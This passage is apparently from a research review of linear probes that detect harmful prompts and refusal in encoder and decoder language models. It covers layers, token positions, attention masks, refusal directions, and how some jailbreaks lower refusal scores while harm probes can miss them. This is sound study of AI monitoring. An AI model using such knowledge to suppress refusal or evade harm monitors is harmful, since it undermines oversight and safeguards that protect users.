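AUROC shows a different pattern across layers than F1 does. The table compares BERT-base and Llama-3.2-1B at their best layers and before the first layer, where each vector reflects only its own token and perhaps its position.

| Dataset | BERT-base, before layer 1 | BERT-base, best layer | Llama-3.2-1B, before layer 1 | Llama-3.2-1B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
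| Human resources | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Social media | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| ToxiGen | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

At their best layers, the two models rank prompts about equally well. On social media BERT ranks them slightly better, although its F1 is about 0.08 to 0.1 lower. A threshold learned from 500 examples may fit BERT's scores less well, or BERT may make more mistakes near the threshold, which can happen even when the AUROCs are similar. In either case, the F1 table overstates the difference in how well the two models separate the classes.

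On the PolyGuard domains, probes on BERT's later layers do barely better than a probe applied before any attention step, which already reaches an AUROC of 0.98. A shallow cue, such as vocabulary, is therefore enough to separate the prompts. Depth matters more on ToxiGen, as expected, because its hate speech was written to avoid obvious words. BERT's AUROC there rises steadily from 0.73 to 0.79 and levels off in layers 10 to 12. BGE-base peaks at layers 9 and 10 of 12, GTE-large at layers 15 and 16 of 24, and UAE-Large at layer 20 of 24. GTE-large reaches 0.84, higher than any of the four decoders.

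This resembles the pattern that Tenney and colleagues found for grammar, where easy cases are settled in early layers and hard ones in later layers. In the embedding models, the signal then weakens. On human resources, BGE-base falls from 0.98 to 0.93 over its last two layers and UAE-Large from 0.99 to 0.94 over its last five, while BERT loses only 0.01. The last layers of an embedding model produce a vector for comparing texts, which may not require keeping the information that distinguishes unsafe prompts. The decoders start near chance, rise quickly and then stay roughly level.

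Ermellino and colleagues do not state which token position they read or how they pooled, but the scores before layer 1 rule out some possibilities. The first token's vector is the same for every text at that point, so a probe reading it would score exactly 0.5. BERT-base, BGE-base and UAE-Large scored between 0.73 and 0.98 before layer 1, which fits a mean over all tokens. GTE-large scored 0.50 on all five datasets before layer 1 and between 0.74 and 0.94 one layer later, which fits reading a single fixed token.

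These scores could also result from reading the closing token in all four encoders. BERT-style models add a position vector before layer 1, so the closing token's vector indicates the text's length. GTE-large uses position information only during attention. If the probes are detecting length, the high early scores would mean that unsafe prompts differ in length from safe ones, an even shallower cue than vocabulary.

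The decoders' scores of 0.52 to 0.65 before layer 1 are too low for a mean of word vectors. They are more consistent with a single final token, such as a full stop or a question mark, which is only a weak clue to harmful intent. So the experiment may well compare averaged encoder states with last-token decoder states.

### A causal test that never runs the model

Ermellino and colleagues go further than detection and describe their direction as causally involved in the model's decisions. To test this, they took unsafe prompts that the probe had caught and moved each hidden state x against the probe's direction ŵ, which has length 1:

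x′ = x − αŵ

They then gave x′ to the same probe and counted how often the label changed to safe. An α of about 4 or less was enough to change nearly all labels. Moving the states in random directions changed almost none.

Algebra guarantees both results. The new score is

w·x′ + b = (w·x + b) − α‖w‖

so it falls in a straight line as α grows and must cross zero. The earlier example had w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −0.1 and a request at (2, 1), which scored 1.9. With α = 2 the state moves to (0.8, −0.6), the score becomes −0.1 and the label changes to safe. The same would happen with any linear probe, including one that had learned to detect final punctuation. A random direction in a space of 768 numbers typically overlaps with ŵ by about 1/√768, or 0.04, so it moves the score about 28 times less.

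The value of α at which labels change measures how far the unsafe examples lie from the boundary, a distance that depends on the scale of the hidden states. The encoders' steeper and more uniform curves may reflect only these distances. A causal test would put x′ back into its layer, run the remaining layers and check whether a decoder stops refusing or an encoder predicts different words for a masked position. Without such a test, the experiment is not evidence that either kind of model uses the direction.

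### Paired statements in 16 models

For *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) wrote pairs of statements on the same subject, one harmful and one safe. This avoided the problem of comparing harmful and harmless texts from different sources. The statements express beliefs, mostly about social groups, and are not requests to the model, so the study concerns harmful content and only indirectly harmful intent.

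Their probe, Contrast-Consistent Search, learns without harm labels. It adds "Yes" or "No" to each statement and learns a direction that gives the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one score is close to 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two scores of 0.5, which favor neither answer, give 0.25. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ measures how strongly the probe classifies the statement as true. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of 0.5, with safe statements above it and harmful ones below.

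This test is narrower than an ordinary harm probe because it succeeds only if the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" also places safe statements on the true side. A model could represent harmfulness clearly along another direction and still score near 50%.

The first of three datasets, "mixed", had 622 pairs, some differing by negation and some by a free rewording. In the second, "not", negation was meant to distinguish harmful statements from safe ones. The word "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence alone is a weak predictor of the label. The third was a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If a probe depends on negation, its accuracy should fall on this control.

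Sample pairs in an extended version of Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) show that the control is imperfect. One pairs "Women are not suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles". Replacing "not" turns the first sentence into nonsense and leaves the second unchanged, so a probe could still tell the two apart by words such as "excel".

The study covered DeBERTa encoders, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama and Gemma decoders, and models that join a BERT encoder to a BERT-based decoder. Sadiekh and colleagues read the first token in encoders and the last token in decoders, at every layer. They also computed two consistency measures. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both members of a pair or rejects both. Polar consistency compares scores that should match, such as those for "Yes" after the safe statement and "No" after the harmful one.

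Across 102 layers of each type per dataset, the medians were almost the same, differing by 0.009 for accuracy, 0.016 for polar consistency and 0.023 for the contradiction index. The encoders' results varied less from layer to layer, which Sadiekh and colleagues attribute to bidirectional attention and stronger anchoring in individual tokens.

The two architectures look alike largely because the method worked poorly on both, so the equal medians are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. The layer counts show that the comparison used only the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. On the first two datasets, only 19% of those models' layers reached an accuracy of 0.625, and 1.6% reached 0.75. Even if all the layers that reached 0.625 belonged to one architecture, they would make up just 38% of its layers, so both medians over the two datasets must be below 0.625. The method did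 better on the larger models, where 52% of layers passed 0.625, but those were all decoders.

The narrower spread has other possible causes. When most scores are close to chance, a narrow spread may only mean that fewer layers score above chance. Fine-tuning may also contribute. About 51 of the 102 encoder layers come from models tuned on hate speech, while 39 of the 102 decoder layers come from models tuned on hate speech or for detoxification, and Sadiekh and colleagues find that such tuning reduces the variation.

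The "ttt" control suggests the same thing. Replacing "not" with "ttt" made the moderate separation between safe and harmful statements collapse in GPT-2 Large, but hardly changed the pattern in the fine-tuned DeBERTa-large. Sadiekh and colleagues suggest that bidirectional attention may make representations more robust but less discriminating. But by the logic of their control, a separation that survives without "not" did not depend on negation, so the probe may have relied on other words in the statements. In earlier tests, BERT was insensitive to negation when predicting missing words.

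The study comes closer to isolating the effect of the attention mask when it compares the two halves of BERT-based encoder-decoder models, because the halves have similar designs. The encoder halves again showed less variation. But the decoder halves can also use the whole encoded input, so their states are not limited to earlier text as a chat model's are.

### What changes along with the mask

Both studies compare finished models, in which several other things differ between encoders and decoders.

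| Difference | Ermellino and colleagues | Sadiekh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | BERT-base has 110 million parameters, the smallest decoder about ten times as many | All compared models are below 2 billion parameters, but GPT-2 Large alone supplies 37 of the 102 decoder layers |
| Training | Three of the four encoders learned to compare texts; the decoders learned to predict the next token | Half of the encoder layers come from models tuned on hate speech, and fewer of the decoder layers from tuned models |
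| Position | Not stated; probably a mean or the closing token in most encoders and the last token in decoders | First token in encoders, last token in decoders |

Some of these differences are as large as the effect in question. In education, GTE-large's F1 is 0.059 higher than that of BERT-base, which has the same kind of mask, and only 0.014 lower than that of Llama-3.2-1B, a decoder. TinyLlama, another decoder, scores 0.894 in education and 0.977 in finance, compared with 0.895 and 0.978 for GTE-large. If models with the same mask differ more than models with different masks, the average gap between the groups is weak evidence of the mask's effect.

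Sadiekh and colleagues read decoders at the end of the text, where the "Yes" or "No" appears. They read encoders at the first token, so attention has to carry that word there before the probe can use it. This makes a poor encoder result hard to interpret, because it could come from the attention mask, from training that never taught the model to put such information at the first token, or from the distance between the two positions.

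Probing the first token, the last token and the mean within each encoder would settle part of this, because the position would change while the mask and training stayed the same. Doing the same in a decoder would show how much the results depend on reading the end of the text. To separate the effect of the mask from those of size and training data, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different masks or change the mask of an existing model.

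The two studies do support the more limited conclusion that linear probes can separate many safe and unsafe prompts in encoders, often as well as in small decoders when measured by AUROC. But in the PolyGuard domains tested layer by layer, probes could achieve most of that separation before BERT had combined information from different words. ToxiGen gives better evidence that an encoder's deeper layers contribute something, though BERT's gain there was only 0.06.

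## Controlled changes of the mask

Several research groups have tried to isolate the effect of the mask, either by training pairs of models on the same data or by changing the mask of a single model. Their experiments used ordinary language tests, reading comprehension, and labelling parts of images, but none tested harm detection. They are therefore only indirectly relevant to harm probes, in that they show which positions come to hold information about the rest of the input.

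### Why the mask and the training objective change together

A decoder learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Training minimises

L_causal = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), summed over all positions t

An encoder such as BERT learns by filling gaps. Training hides a random set H of tokens and minimises

L_masked = −Σ log p(x_i | the tokens that are not hidden), summed over the positions i in H

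Next-token prediction would be trivial with a bidirectional mask, because the position that predicts token 6 could attend to token 6. Filling in missing tokens works best when the model can attend to the text on both sides. So even carefully matched causal and bidirectional models usually differ in both their mask and their training objective.

The objective also affects what the last layer has to contain. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compares models trained for translation and for language modelling. In the language model, the final state at one token has to predict the next token, while the top layer of the translation encoder only passes information to a decoder. The next-token objective therefore does little to preserve the current token's identity in the last layer. A gap-filling model, however, has to identify a hidden token at that token's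 own position. A probe on the last layer could detect this difference even if the two models had the same mask.

### Pairs trained on the same data

The largest matched set is Ettin, which Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Seq vs Seq*. It pairs encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both members of a pair have the same number of layers and the same vector size, and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, so they differ only in the mask and the objective. The decoder still gets more feedback from that text, because it predicts every token, while the encoder predicts 30% of them for most of its training.

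One of the main tests was MNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. After fine-tuning, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3% and its paired decoder scored 88.2%. Even the encoder with 150 million parameters beat that decoder, scoring 89.2%. The decoders did better on average on tasks closer to text generation.

Weller and colleagues then turned decoders into encoders by letting each token attend to later ones and training the models to fill gaps for another 50 billion tokens. LLM2Vec, a similar 2024 method, used about 10 billion. On MNLI, the converted models scored about the same as the original decoders, and the 400-million-parameter encoder still beat the converted 1-billion decoder. The 1-billion model had only about a third of the conversion training, but the longer training hardly helped the smaller models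 either. Conversion helped more with retrieval (finding the passage that answers a query), where the converted 400-million decoder scored 41.4 and the encoder of the same size scored 42.2.

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same sequence of English web text, with 100 billion tokens in the main runs. They fine-tuned all the models with a bidirectional mask and used mean pooling for classification. Any difference in the results therefore comes from pretraining, where the mask and the objective again changed together. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two, in per cent. "Masked" means gap-filling with 40% of the tokens hidden.

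| Task | 610M, masked | 610M, causal | 1B, masked | 1B, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 91.4 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 87.0 | 84.1 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 82.6 | 75.5 | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Find the names in a text (mean of three sets) | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 77.8 | 69.4 | 79.9 | 70.5 |

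The kind of pretraining hardly matters for judging a film review or finding names, but it matters a lot for comparing two pieces of text, as in MNLI. A single word such as "dreadful" often settles whether a review is positive. A harm dataset resembles the review task if a few alarming words separate the classes, but is closer to MNLI if the harm depends on how the parts of a request fit together. If that analogy holds, a comparison of encoders and decoders on easy harm prompts would find almost no difference, and that result would be weak evidence about harder prompts.

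The MNLI gap probably overstates the weakness of causal pretraining. The causal models had to adapt to an unfamiliar mask during fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not try the more natural way to use a decoder, which is to fine-tune it with its causal mask and read the last token. The 1-billion-parameter causal model also did worse on MNLI than the 610-million-parameter one, which suggests that the score depends on more than how much the models had learned about language.

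### Does a converted decoder catch up?

The two studies disagree about conversion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues continued to train their 610-million models on gap-filling, starting either from the causal model or from the one that had filled gaps all along. These are the average accuracies on the three classification tasks:

| Extra gap-filling steps | Started causal | Started masked |
|---|---|---|
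| 0 | 83.6 | 87.0 |
| 2,000 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| 12,000 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| 22,000 | 88.4 | 87.5 |

The converted decoder finished ahead, and it also led on retrieval and finding names, but it stayed about a point behind on question answering. A mixed schedule also worked well when training from scratch. Over 42,000 steps, a model that spent the first 10,000 on next-token prediction averaged 87.9 on classification, compared with 87.0 for a model trained on gap-filling throughout. The paper concludes that starting from an existing decoder is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

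Weller and colleagues reply that 100 billion tokens is too little training for a fair comparison, because next-token prediction gives feedback at every token and so has an early advantage. The training curves support part of this argument. After 5,000 steps, the causal model averaged 78.6 on classification and the masked model 72.5, but by 20,000 steps the masked model led 85.6 to 82.7.

The disagreement could also come from how much conversion training the models received relative to their original training. The smaller study's 22,000 steps come to about 52 billion tokens, and the Ettin conversions used 50 billion. That is half of what the smaller study's decoder had seen before conversion, but only about a fortieth of what an Ettin decoder had seen. Developers train current chat models on trillions of tokens, so opening the mask of such a model and training it briefly is closer to the Ettin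 case.

Converted decoders nevertheless hold the top places on public leaderboards for text embeddings. Those models have 7 billion parameters or more, and hardly any encoders of that size exist for comparison. Weller and colleagues expect that a 3-billion-parameter encoder would beat them, but their largest model has 1 billion parameters.

### The same weights under two masks

Suganthan and colleagues changed the mask without new pretraining. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 decoders, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the tasks of GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI and SST-2. The starting weights, data and dropout rate stayed the same, while the mask and the pooling method varied. The scores are averages over GLUE.

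| Pooling | 2B, causal | 2B, bidirectional | 9B, causal | 9B, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens | – | 88.7 | – | 90.4 |
| Mean | 84.5 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Attention | 86.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| Last token | 88.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 90.9 |

Under the causal mask, reading the last token clearly works best. Under the bidirectional mask, the choice of pooling method matters much less, and the best method differs between the two sizes. This fits the ten-token example, in which the result depended on the pooling method only under the causal mask.

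Gemma scores higher overall with a bidirectional mask, although its pretraining was entirely causal. Suganthan and colleagues compare the best of several bidirectional results with each causal one, which gives a lead of 0.8 points for the smaller model. When both masks use last-token pooling, the lead is 0.5 points at either model size. Most of that lead comes from two small tasks, RTE and MRPC, which have 277 and 408 test examples. Switching to a bidirectional mask therefore seems to bring little benefit for a probe that reads the last token.

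The loss from mean pooling under a causal mask also varies by task. In the 2-billion model with mean pooling, replacing the causal mask with a bidirectional one raises the average score by 4.9 points, and RTE accounts for about 60% of that gain. RTE is the same kind of task as MNLI but has only 2,490 training examples. Its score rises from 61.0% to 87.3%, while the score for film reviews rises only from 96.2% to 97.0%. On MNLI, which has almost 393,000 training examples, the gain is about one point. With enough data, fine-tuning can apparently teach a causal model to produce a useful mean-pooled representation. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so the small tasks may be the better guide for probes.

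Most surprisingly, after fine-tuning with an open mask, pooling the first tokens came within 0.7 points of the best method at both sizes. This method reads one token per class, so it reads two for a yes-or-no task. During pretraining, the causal mask had kept Gemma from using its first position to represent the rest of a text, but this did not make the first positions permanently useless. The experiment does not show that a linear probe would find anything in those positions without fine-tuning.

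### Options that come before the passage

Reordering a prompt also tests the mask, because moving a passage changes which tokens can attend to it. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoders reading-comprehension questions with four answer options. One version of each prompt put the passage before the question and options, and the other put it after them. The model, question and wording were the same in both versions.

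Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which is close to the models' accuracy with no passage. When the passage comes last, the model computes the option states without it. The final position can attend to both the options and the passage, but the model has to match them there using those option states.

Ok and Lee tested two other explanations: that the models were unfamiliar with the passage coming last, and that they forgot the options. Five worked examples of that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, though they should have helped more if unfamiliarity were the problem. The models also remembered the options, repeating them correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first.

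Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%, for the same reason that repeating a whole prompt can help. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points, presumably because the model writes its reasoning after both the options and the passage.

Two further experiments changed the model's internal computation:

- **Blocking attention.** With the passage first, they set the attention from option tokens to passage tokens to −∞ before softmax. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.
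- **Replacing states.** With the passage last, they replaced the option states in the middle and later layers with those from the other prompt order. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%.

The blocking result is hard to interpret because blocking should put the options in the same situation as when the passage comes last, yet the score fell 12 points below that level. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 98% to 25%, which is chance level, although it scored 93% with the passage last. The block must have disrupted something else in that model, perhaps because its training had not included such gaps in attention. Replacing the states is more convincing on average, but four of the six Llama models got slightly or clearly worse, and the gains came mostly from Qwen and Gemma models.

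Ok and Lee report a near-zero gap between prompt orders for BERT and similar bidirectional encoders, but those models averaged between 21% and 24%, and guessing would give 25%. A model that can't do the task will show no effect of prompt order, whatever its mask. Better evidence comes from Flan-T5, whose encoder processes the whole prompt bidirectionally. Its largest version scored 77.4% with the passage first and 76.0% with it last. Dream, a diffusion language model, scored 77.6% and 78.0%, compared with 61.6% without the passage, so it used the passage in either position. These models differ from the 21 decoders in training as well as in the mask.

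The effect also occurs in models without attention. FalconMamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads from left to right without attention, had a gap of about 18 points. The effect seems to depend on earlier states being fixed before later text arrives.

A harm probe could run into the same problem. For example, a user might write "How do I kill it?" and then paste a long log showing that "it" is a Python process. A probe on a decoder's last token has access to both the question and the log, but in this study access was often not enough. Larger models may do better. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% with the passage first, 75.5% with it last and 66.4% without it, so the late passage helped, but less than an early one.

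### The first patch of an image

*From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to harm probing because it trained linear probes on frozen hidden states, though to label images. It studied models that join an image encoder to Vicuna-7B, a decoder. The image encoder cuts a picture into 576 or 729 patches and produces a vector for each. A small network called an adapter converts these vectors into a form the decoder can use, and the decoder processes the patches in order from top left to bottom right.

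They trained each model twice on the same images and text. In one version every token had a causal mask. In the other, image patches could attend to each other in both directions and everything else stayed causal. At each layer, a linear probe then had to classify what each patch shows, such as a wall or the sky. With an image encoder called CLIP, the accuracy at the first three patches was:

| Patch | Causal | Bidirectional among patches | Difference |
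|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.620 | 0.763 | 0.144 |
| Second | 0.685 | 0.793 | 0.108 |
| Third | 0.707 | 0.793 | 0.086 |

The difference between the two masks keeps shrinking at later patches, and the results are similar once a patch has a modest number of earlier neighbours. Under the causal mask, accuracy at the earliest patches did not improve from layer to layer, as expected if more layers can't supply information from later positions.

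The first patch can reach 0.62 without attending to any other patch, partly because its own content is informative and partly because the image encoder has already mixed in information from the whole picture. The first word of a text has no such information from later words, so the causal penalty there could be larger than 14 points. However, context may add little to an opening word like "how" when the label concerns that word alone.

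A second experiment shows that attention between patches partly determines how the probe labels them. Wu and colleagues looked at images in which the probe mistook patches of ceiling for sky. When they blocked attention to the patches labelled sky, the errors disappeared in earlier layers. When they blocked attention to the patches correctly labelled ceiling, more errors remained. The weights and probes were the same in each run, so blocking attention caused the change.

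The mask had little effect on the best overall score for two of the three image encoders. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. It rose from 40.7% to 41.2% with CLIP and from 44.5% to 44.8% with DINOv2. With SigLIP, it rose from 35.4% to 41.3%, and the best layer moved from 12 to 32. A layer that works best under one mask may therefore be a poor choice under another, though only SigLIP showed a large effect and there was one model for each combination of encoder and mask.

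### Separating the mask from the objective

Charpentier and Samuel come closest to varying the mask and the training objective separately. They trained small models on different mixtures of next-token prediction and gap-filling. Under both objectives, the model predicts a token from its output at the previous position. They then fine-tuned each model on MNLI with causal and bidirectional masks.

For the model trained only on next-token prediction, the bidirectional mask added 0.7 points, which is within the noise. It added 1.2 points when about 6% of the training was gap-filling, and over 3 points with more gap-filling.

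Without fine-tuning, the effect of training is far larger. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, adding the 6% of gap-filling to training raised accuracy under the bidirectional mask by 33 percentage points. The purely causal model was also the only one that didn't do best with a bidirectional mask. Training a harm probe on an ordinary chat model with its mask opened is therefore risky. The first token could reflect the whole request, but the states might be much worse than those the model normally computes.

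Earlier training also affects performance when the mask is the same. Weller and colleagues converted a 1-billion-parameter encoder into a decoder and compared it with its paired decoder, running both with a causal mask. The converted encoder scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test (37.0% against 27.0%), but lower on school mathematics problems (18.9% against 32.0%).

We can therefore attribute some differences to the causal mask with fair confidence. Early positions lack later context because the mask blocks attention to later tokens, and this effect appeared both when researchers moved the passage and when they opened the mask between image patches. The advantage of last-token pooling in decoders also comes largely from the mask, since it nearly vanished when the same Gemma weights ran with bidirectional attention.

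How much a model gains from a bidirectional mask depends on its training. The general lead of encoders in classification is harder to explain. In the Ettin pairs, it was about 3 points on MNLI at 400 million parameters, while changing only Gemma's mask added half a point at the last token. This suggests most of the lead comes from pretraining rather than from the mask used when reading the states. But both large studies combined a bidirectional mask with gap-filling in pretraining, so they can't separate the effects of the two. A model trained to fill gaps under a causal mask would help separate them, because it would share its objective with the encoder and its mask with the decoder.

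None of these studies ran a harm probe on a matched encoder and decoder. The experiment is feasible because the Ettin models and their training data are public. It would give both members of a pair the same prompts, freeze the models, and train probes on the first token, the mean and the last token. The existing results suggest that the encoder and decoder would differ slightly at the last token and more for the mean, especially when the harm depends on a combination of words. If every prompt began with the same token, a probe on the decoder's first token could only score at chance, while the encoder's score would show whether gap-filling training alone brings information about harm to that position. The Ettin models have had no chat training, so the experiment could test how they represent harmful content but not refusal.

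## Token positions in causal chat models

Chat training teaches a decoder to refuse some requests. A probe on a chat model can therefore pick up both the harmfulness of a request and the upcoming refusal, which usually occur together. Under the causal mask, only the last token of the request and the template tokens after it (positions 10 to 15 in the earlier example) can reflect the whole request. Several studies find that harmfulness is easier to read at position 10 and refusal at position 15, although the evidence for a clear separation is mixed.

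### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the post-instruction tokens. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones and found a direction at these tokens that accompanies refusal.

The best token position for measuring a "refusal direction" varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama's template, that token marks the end of the user's turn, as position 11 does. A refusal direction may therefore come from the token right after the request or from one several tokens later.

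Llorente-Saguer points out that the formula is the same mean difference used to compute a harm direction. Suppose a model refuses all 100 harmful examples and accepts all 100 harmless ones. Sorting the examples by harmfulness or by refusal then gives the same two groups and the same direction, which could represent either property. To tell the two properties apart, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

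### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds of exception. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing, even though the request is unchanged. This suggested that refusal forms in the template, so they compared the last token of the request (t_inst) with the last token of the prompt (t_post-inst).

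At each position they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average the exceptions were closer to. In one version of the test, the measure is a difference between two cosines:

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

If h has a cosine of 0.8 with the first average and 0.6 with the second, s is 0.2, and the request falls on the refused harmful side. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

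| Request | Closer average at t_inst | Closer average at t_post-inst |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Requests group by harmfulness at t_inst, but at t_post-inst they group by whether the model goes on to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring positions, averaging over the middle layers. Only at t_inst did both the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused fall on the side that matches their harmfulness in every model. The causal mask could explain why this doesn't hold for tokens before t_inst, since they can't attend to the end of the request, but it can't explain why it doesn't hold for the template tokens, which can attend to the whole request.

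They acknowledge that the grouping at t_post-inst could still be based on harmfulness if the model had misjudged the exceptions, answering a harmful request because it took the request to be harmless. The grouping at t_inst makes this less likely, but the model could change its assessment in the tokens between the two positions.

The result at t_inst may also reflect which token ends the request, since that token varies between requests while the last template token is always the same. If the two classes came from AdvBench and Alpaca with the final punctuation left in, t_inst would be a full stop for one class and usually a word for the other. Harmful requests would then group together at t_inst whether or not the model refused them, which is the pattern in the table. Matching the final tokens of the two classes would rule this out.

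### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether the two directions affect the model's output differently. They took the harm direction from t_inst and the refusal direction from t_post-inst, and added each to the hidden states while the model ran. Both made the model refuse harmless requests, so this experiment did not distinguish between them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model that recognises harm should answer with a word of agreement instead of a refusal word. The prompt in their conference slides states what the user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

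| Request in the prompt | Answer with no change | Change along the harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In the cake row, adding the harm direction moves the answer away from "No", so this direction does more than make refusal words more likely. Adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No" in the bomb row, which shows that it has an effect in this task and pushes towards "No" whatever the request. The cake row alone would not show this effect, because the answer there stays at "No".

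This is much stronger evidence than the grouping. If the direction only marked a final full stop, it is not obvious why it would change the answer about the cake. The test also counters the objection about misjudged requests, because adding the refusal direction usually doesn't make the model call a harmless request harmful.

The meaning of the refusal direction is less clear. A model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer. The direction might represent a decision not to help, or it might just make negative opening words more likely. Zhao and colleagues lean towards the second view and describe the direction as a shallow refusal signal. Their steering results come from Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

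Zhao and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. These prompts scored low for refusal overall, but some still scored high for harmfulness. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its harmfulness scores largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) starts from this separation between harmfulness and refusal and fine-tunes models to link the two directions across the prompt and the reply.

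### What the last token draws on

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked where the last token of the prompt gets the information that leads to a refusal. That token can attend directly to the words of the request, or to template tokens that already carry information from those words. They studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of tokens.

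The first measurement was the shift in attention between harmless and harmful requests. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights. A head's shift is the total attention that the last token gives to the template tokens after the request when the request is harmful, minus the total when it is harmless. A head that gives these tokens 0.5 of its attention on harmful requests and 0.3 on harmless ones has a shift of 0.2.

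The large shifts in attention were mostly towards the template. In one head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B, the last token attended mainly to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

Attention weights alone don't show that the information matters, so they also changed what the last token receives. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced the value vectors from one region with those from a harmless request and left the other region alone. The effect is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

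effect = (score after replacement − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

If harmful requests score −4, harmless ones score 6, and the replacement gives 1, the effect is 5/10, or 0.5. Replacing the template's values in a few important heads had a large effect. Replacing the request's values had little effect, and in most models the effect remained much smaller than the template's even with many more heads.

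The model still uses the request, because the template tokens get their information from it. The replacement only cuts the direct route from the request to the last token, so most of the relevant information seems to travel in two steps, from the request to the template tokens and then to the last token. This fits the drop in refusals when the post-instruction tokens are missing.

The experiment can't show whether the information concerns harm or refusal. Leong and colleagues call their score a measure of compliance, but they built it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last token. The score separated the two classes with 98.7% accuracy on average. They didn't test it on exceptions like those of Zhao and colleagues to check which property it tracks.

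They also trained a harm probe at each of the last five template positions in Llama-3-8B. Successful jailbreaks lowered the share of prompts classed as harmful at all five positions. For failed jailbreaks, the share at the final positions started low and rose sharply in the middle layers. A probe in the template may therefore miss some successful jailbreaks that a probe at t_inst would catch. However, the two studies used different tests, and no experiment here compares the positions on the same jailbreaks.

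### Four readouts in small models

Llorente-Saguer tested more models, but smaller ones, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters in the main experiments. The 12 models come from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family includes a base model, a chat model, and a version of the chat model that other developers altered so that it no longer refuses.

For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and chose a layer using 50 more of each. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, including some from three sources not used for fitting.

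The study uses four readouts: maximum and last-token pooling, each with and without the chat template. The main results for all 12 models use maximum pooling without the template. The other three readouts cover only the four chat models, so the table includes only those models.

| Readout | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, no template | 0.984 | 0.813 |
| Maximum, with template | 0.990 | Not reported |
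| Last token, no template | 0.972 | 0.693 |
| Last token, with template | 0.993 | 0.908 |

Adding the template to the last-token readout raises AUROC by only 0.021, but it cuts the share of harmful requests missed at a 1% false positive rate from 31% to 9%. That share fell for every model, by between 14 percentage points (Qwen2.5) and 30 (Qwen3.5). The template also moves the last token from below the maximum to the best result in the table.

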